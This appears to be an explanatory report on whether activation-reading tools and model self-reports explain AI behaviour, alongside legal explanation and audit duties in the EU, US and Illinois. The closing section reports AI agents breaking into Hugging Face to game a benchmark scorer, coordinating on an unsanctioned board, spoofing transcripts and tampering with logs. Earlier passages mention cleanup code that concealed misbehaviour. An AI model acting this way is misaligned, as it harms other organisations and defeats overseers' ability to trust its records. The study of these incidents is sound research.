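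Another AI agent, the predictor, then reads the original conversation and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. This tests counterfactual simulatability with a machine as the reader. Some predictors could also examine the model's activations up to five times through an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The researchers chose these tools because they had all helped in earlier auditing games.

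The score is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
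| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools beat simply reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The researchers got the same result with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. Allowing more queries or showing the predictor more tokens at a time didn't help.

### Reading activations and tracing causes

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. The natural-language autoencoder changed Claude's answer on 16 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones, usually towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. Claude's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

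In one case where the autoencoder misled the predictor, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen the name because it was well known. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared only in the default setting and had correctly predicted that changing it would matter.

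The researchers think the tools failed because their outputs rarely state what caused what. The outputs usually mention both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictor already has both from the conversation. The natural-language autoencoder explicitly stated the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6 per cent). Vaguer clues appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones. Adding these clues to predictions made from the conversation alone improved the score by only 0.001.

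This reflects a general difference between reading activations and tracing causes through them. A description that mentions both an applicant's district and her heavy debts would be the same whichever of the two had caused the refusal. To find out which did, an auditor could ablate the pattern for the district and see whether the model still refuses. Gradients can estimate the effect of that ablation, which may be why they helped in *Pando* when most other tools didn't. But tracing causes doesn't always help. Circuit tracing, whose attribution graphs leave part of the influence on an output unexplained, gave no uplift in *Pando*.

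CHIVE could not test interventions in this way. Each claim's correct answer is the result of an intervention on the prompt, so a predictor that could intervene might run that experiment, or one close to it, instead of predicting the outcome. The negative result therefore applies only to three tools that read activations, and doesn't show that ablation or steering is useless to auditors. The researchers don't know whether activations lack the causal information or current tools fail to extract it. They also don't know the highest achievable score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

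In a post accompanying *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers caution that the task is a stand-in for the cases where people most want interpretability tools. Anyone who can run the model can test an edited prompt directly, but there is often no such test for whether a model privately suspected that it was being evaluated. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE were also simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in stories. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, might have a clearer internal representation. The researchers still consider the result discouraging for harder cases, since the tools didn't help even where the causes were simple.

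Auditors often use these tools to support claims about what a model believed, and such claims usually imply that the belief affected what the model did. Evidence that a model regarded bypassing a restriction as legitimate, for example, is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed it without that belief. The researchers recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive and checking them with interventions where possible.

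One defence of the tools is that they suggest hypotheses for other experiments to test. The CHIVE researchers looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. This suggests that an auditor with a specific behaviour to explain may be able to think of the cause without the tool, although four cases are too few to settle this. The tools could still help auditors search many conversations for problems that nobody has noticed.

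### Training models to predict their own behaviour

The researchers also used CHIVE's experiments as training data. They showed a model one of its own conversations and trained it to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would have changed its behaviour.

They then tested the models on planted hints, which had not been part of this training. In one test, a user described a personal conflict and said who they thought was to blame, and the model had to predict whether its answer would have been different without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that it would. After training, it predicted this in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer and in 9 per cent of those where it hadn't. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B improved less on this test, identifying only 11 per cent of the cases where the opinion had changed its answer. On new investigations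 from CHIVE, both trained models came within 0.03 of the score Claude Opus 4.8 achieved by reading the same conversations.

The models could have made these gains just by learning patterns in behaviour that an outsider could also learn, without learning to report their own internal causes. To test whether a model had access to information about itself that outsiders lack, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen's behaviour, then did the same with data about Llama's. With such access, each model should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but neither did. An earlier study of planted hints had found such an advantage for the same two models, so the question remains open.

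Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

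## What laws require and what developers report

Laws that give people a right to an explanation mostly require disclosure of which facts about a person counted in a decision, while audit laws mostly require checks on whether a developer followed its own procedures. Neither kind requires much detail about a model's internal steps, but developers and outside investigators sometimes publish explanations that they say go further than any of these laws require.

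### The European right to an explanation

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. The phrase could have meant anything from one sentence to a complete algorithm until the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the range in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

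A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK was entitled to more, but the company added nothing. The court that had to enforce this ruling appointed an expert, who drew up a list of what the company should disclose:

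- the personal data it had processed
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of the scores the same rule had produced over the surrounding year, so that she could check the answer. Together, these disclosures would have been close to a full mechanism, like the small lender's equations with one applicant's numbers filled in.

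The Court of Justice required a shorter explanation. A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. A company also cannot refuse to explain a calculation on the ground that it is complicated.

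The Court suggested that, for this kind of profiling, the Austrian court could find it transparent and intelligible enough to state how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a contrastive explanation, and it requires no account of what happened between input and output. The Court did not rule that such a statement is always sufficient, or that a company must provide one.

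The judgment is stricter about faithfulness than about depth. The explanation must describe the procedure the company "actually" applied, not a simpler and more flattering one. The Court applied this to CK's contradictory scores. If the profiling that led to the refusal differed from what the company had described to her, the company must explain how it reached the real result.

If a bank uses a language model, a record of the activations would fail for the same reason as a description of every step, and an attribution graph with hundreds of nodes probably would too. A reason that the model gave when asked afterwards would be short enough, but the bank would have no grounds for presenting it as the procedure actually applied. The bank could instead rerun the application with lower repayments and report the level at which the answer changed.

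CK still has limited means of checking an explanation herself. The Austrian court had asked whether the information must be extensive enough for her to establish that the decision was really based on it, but the Court of Justice did not include such a requirement in its ruling. She can demand her personal data and check that they are correct, but that would not show whether the company had described its procedure truthfully.

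If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may have. An official may therefore examine the formula while the applicant receives a short account of it. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

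### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Under the text in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III, except those under its second point. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

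Unlike the GDPR right, this one also applies to partly automated decisions, so it would cover a refusal by a loan officer who relied on a model's recommendation. The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation using the system. For a loan, that is the bank, not the company that trained the model. A bank may have no access to the weights, but it could describe the model's role without them.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, though its present legal effect is less certain. The AI Act became generally applicable on that date, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Six days earlier, a European Union amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had come into force and postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. Those rules now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and the law firm Cobalt lists creditworthiness assessment among the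 uses affected. But the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, where the European Commission's *Article 86* page lists it under remedies.

A bank could still resist an applicant who relied on Article 86 today. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. Another provision exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use when Chapter III starts to apply, unless the design later changes significantly. Read literally, this could place every credit model now in use outside Article 86, at least for private lenders. A court would have to decide whether to accept that reading.

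The applicant may also not know that a high-risk system was used, and so not know to ask about it. Article 26(11) of the Act requires that people be told when such a system was used in a decision about them, but it is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* tracks this duty separately as a right of the people affected.

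The phrase "main elements" also leaves unclear how much an explanation must include. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. By that standard, the bank would have to name the debt figure it used, because the applicant could not spot an error in it otherwise. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and a similar right already exists under the GDPR.

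### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law began requiring lenders to give reasons for refusing credit much earlier. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. A statement that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

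The official commentary on Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons that lenders must give, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It does not require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

The reasons must nevertheless accurately describe factors that the lender considered, and a lender with a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant would find it hard to see what that has to do with repaying a loan.

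Lenders have some freedom in choosing which reasons count as principal. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems, and they can give different answers. Suppose a lender awards points for three factors:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| Debts | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Employment record | 5 | 12 | 7 |

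The applicant fell furthest short on her employment record (7 points) when compared with applicants who just passed, but on income (8 points) when compared with all applicants. A lender could list either reason first and still follow the commentary. Shapley values depend on a baseline in the same way. The comparison with applicants who just passed seems more useful to someone who wants to know what would have got her the loan, although even that comparison does not show which change would have been enough.

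Both methods also assume that the model assigns points to each factor. A language model given an application as text does not, so a lender would first have to find out which facts affected the output, for example by changing them one at a time.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 stating that using a complex algorithm does not exempt a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents on many subjects. The duty to give these reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, which the circulars only interpret, so it applies whether or not either circular is still in effect.

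The applicant whose repayments took up 47 per cent of her income would receive a different letter under each of the three rules. The wording in the last column is illustrative, and no authority has approved it.

| Rule | Decisions covered | A short explanation that might satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Significant decisions by automated means alone | "We compared your repayments with your income. They came to 47 per cent, and at 40 per cent we would have approved the loan." |
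| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on a high-risk system's output | "A model assessed your file and a loan officer followed its result. The main element was your repayments." |
| Regulation B | Refusals of credit by any method | "Ratio of repayments to income" |

She learns most from the GDPR letter because it gives her an amount to aim for. But it covers only the input and the output, so it could not show whether the repayments served as a proxy for something else.

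### What auditors can demand

The AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models. The Commission can request documents, and it can evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a serious risk. For an evaluation, it can ask for access through an API (an interface that takes prompts and returns outputs) or through other suitable technical means, including source code.

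API access alone would show only the model's behaviour. Source code describes the network's design but not what it learned, which is in the weights. The reference to other technical means seems broad enough to include weights or activations, but the provision does not name them, so a developer could dispute a request for them. The Commission's powers therefore permit it to examine a model's internals but do not make this a standard part of supervision.

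The Omnibus gave the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the Act, new powers over finished AI systems, such as a chatbot from the company that also developed the underlying model. A bank that uses another company's model generally remains under national supervision. The office can order operators "to provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", but the text sets no minimum depth for the explanations. Its officials can also inspect premises, question staff and bring in independent experts, and it can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

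A new Illinois law is the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they have annual revenue above 500 million dollars and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The audit is about compliance. The Act requires these developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and the auditor reports whether they have substantially met its requirements. She also assesses their internal controls, including whether the responsible senior staff have enough authority. The Act does not require her to explain an output or to find out why a model behaves as it does.

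The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for this task. The Act defines model weights, but it uses the term in connection with protecting them from theft and tampering, and does not list them among the materials for an audit. Access to a model's internals would therefore depend on what the developer had promised. If its framework stated that it checks activations for signs of deception before each release, the auditor could reasonably ask for the results of those checks. If the framework relied on behavioural tests, she would have little basis for requesting information about internals.

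The developer can also require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict what she copies or writes down. It publishes her report with redactions, and the state receives the redacted version. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The auditor may therefore know more about the evidence than the officials who have to act on it.

The Act requires little causal explanation in other documents either. After a critical safety incident, a developer must report within 72 hours the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short plain statement of what happened, but need not give a cause. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments before releasing a model, and may do so in a system card, the report that developers often publish with a new model. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk,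 although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

### Internal evidence in Anthropic's system cards

In its system cards, Anthropic uses tools that read a model's activations, which is more than the Illinois law requires. *Would this change your answer?*, a paper co-written by Anthropic staff, quotes the claim, from recent cards, that a model "knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior".

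Without any tool, a reader of the transcript can see what the code in this example did, and may be able to guess that it would hide something. The internal evidence is supposed to add that the model represented the code as concealment while working. This could matter a great deal to an auditor, because a model that tidies up files carelessly and one that hides its mistakes may produce the same code.

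The evidence for such a claim is a description of the model's activations from a tool like a natural-language autoencoder. Even if the description mentions concealment, the model might have written the code for another reason, such as an instruction to leave the directory clean.

Timing is also a problem, because researchers often take these readings after the model has acted, when the misbehaviour is already part of the text it is processing. A representation of past deception could be very different from an intention to deceive. The claim can explain the code only if the concept was active before the model wrote it.

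Investigators may also concentrate on cases where a tool's output was unusually specific or surprising. These outputs could be more informative than average, but readers cannot tell from a few striking examples how often the tool is right. Most case studies in system cards do not report what a person would have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is unclear how much the tool contributed. The researchers suggest that future cards separate what was visible in the transcript from what only the tool revealed.

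Reading a model's activations does not intervene on them, and in the CHIVE experiments such readings did not help predict what would change a model's behaviour. Researchers could test the claim about the cleanup code by suppressing the pattern for concealment and running the model again from the same point. If it still wrote the same code, the concept was probably not the reason. They could also change the prompt so that there was nothing to hide, but this might change the rest of the task too. The researchers acknowledge that tests that isolate the supposed cause are often difficult to design.

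### METR's account of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. According to The Decoder, OpenAI at first reported that the agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, independently examined the agents' motives. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

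Their explanation differed from OpenAI's. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the main motive they reconstructed was to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked. The scorer is the program that decides whether an answer counts as a success. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, adds that the agents had found a universal way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats.

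Both explanations fit an agent trying to get a high score, but they suggest different remedies. If the agents were trying to get the solutions, OpenAI could store them more securely. That would not remove the motive if the agents already had a way to cheat and were trying to find out whether it would pass. The added detail is therefore useful, even though it traces the causes only one step further back.

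The explanation rests on records of what the agents did and wrote, including their reasoning. Such records can be incomplete, since written reasoning often omits causes, and in this case some were also false. noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Greenblatt reports that the agents also tried to tamper with logs.

A motive inferred from records this way is still a hypothesis about causes. Researchers could test it in a closed copy of the benchmark by giving a full description of the scorer to some groups of agents and not to others. If curiosity about the scorer was the main motive, agents with the description should attempt a similar attack much less often. Researchers could give another group the solutions instead, to test OpenAI's original explanation.

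A wish to understand the benchmark's scorer also cannot by itself explain why some agents joined the attack and others did not, since all of them were working on the same benchmark. About 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The difference might come from what each agent had read on the board, chance differences between runs, or how each represented the plan internally. Comparing the activations of agents that joined with those of agents that had read the same messages but stayed out could help distinguish these possibilities.

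The agents' wish to understand a scorer does not explain why they pursued it by breaking into another company's systems. Explaining that requires examining their training. The Decoder reports that METR, before its investigation, had called on AI companies to examine the motives behind serious incidents and how training and deployment had produced those motives. An account of the agents' reasoning can identify their motives. To explain how training and deployment produced them, investigators would need access to earlier versions of the model or to its training data, and probably more than six days.
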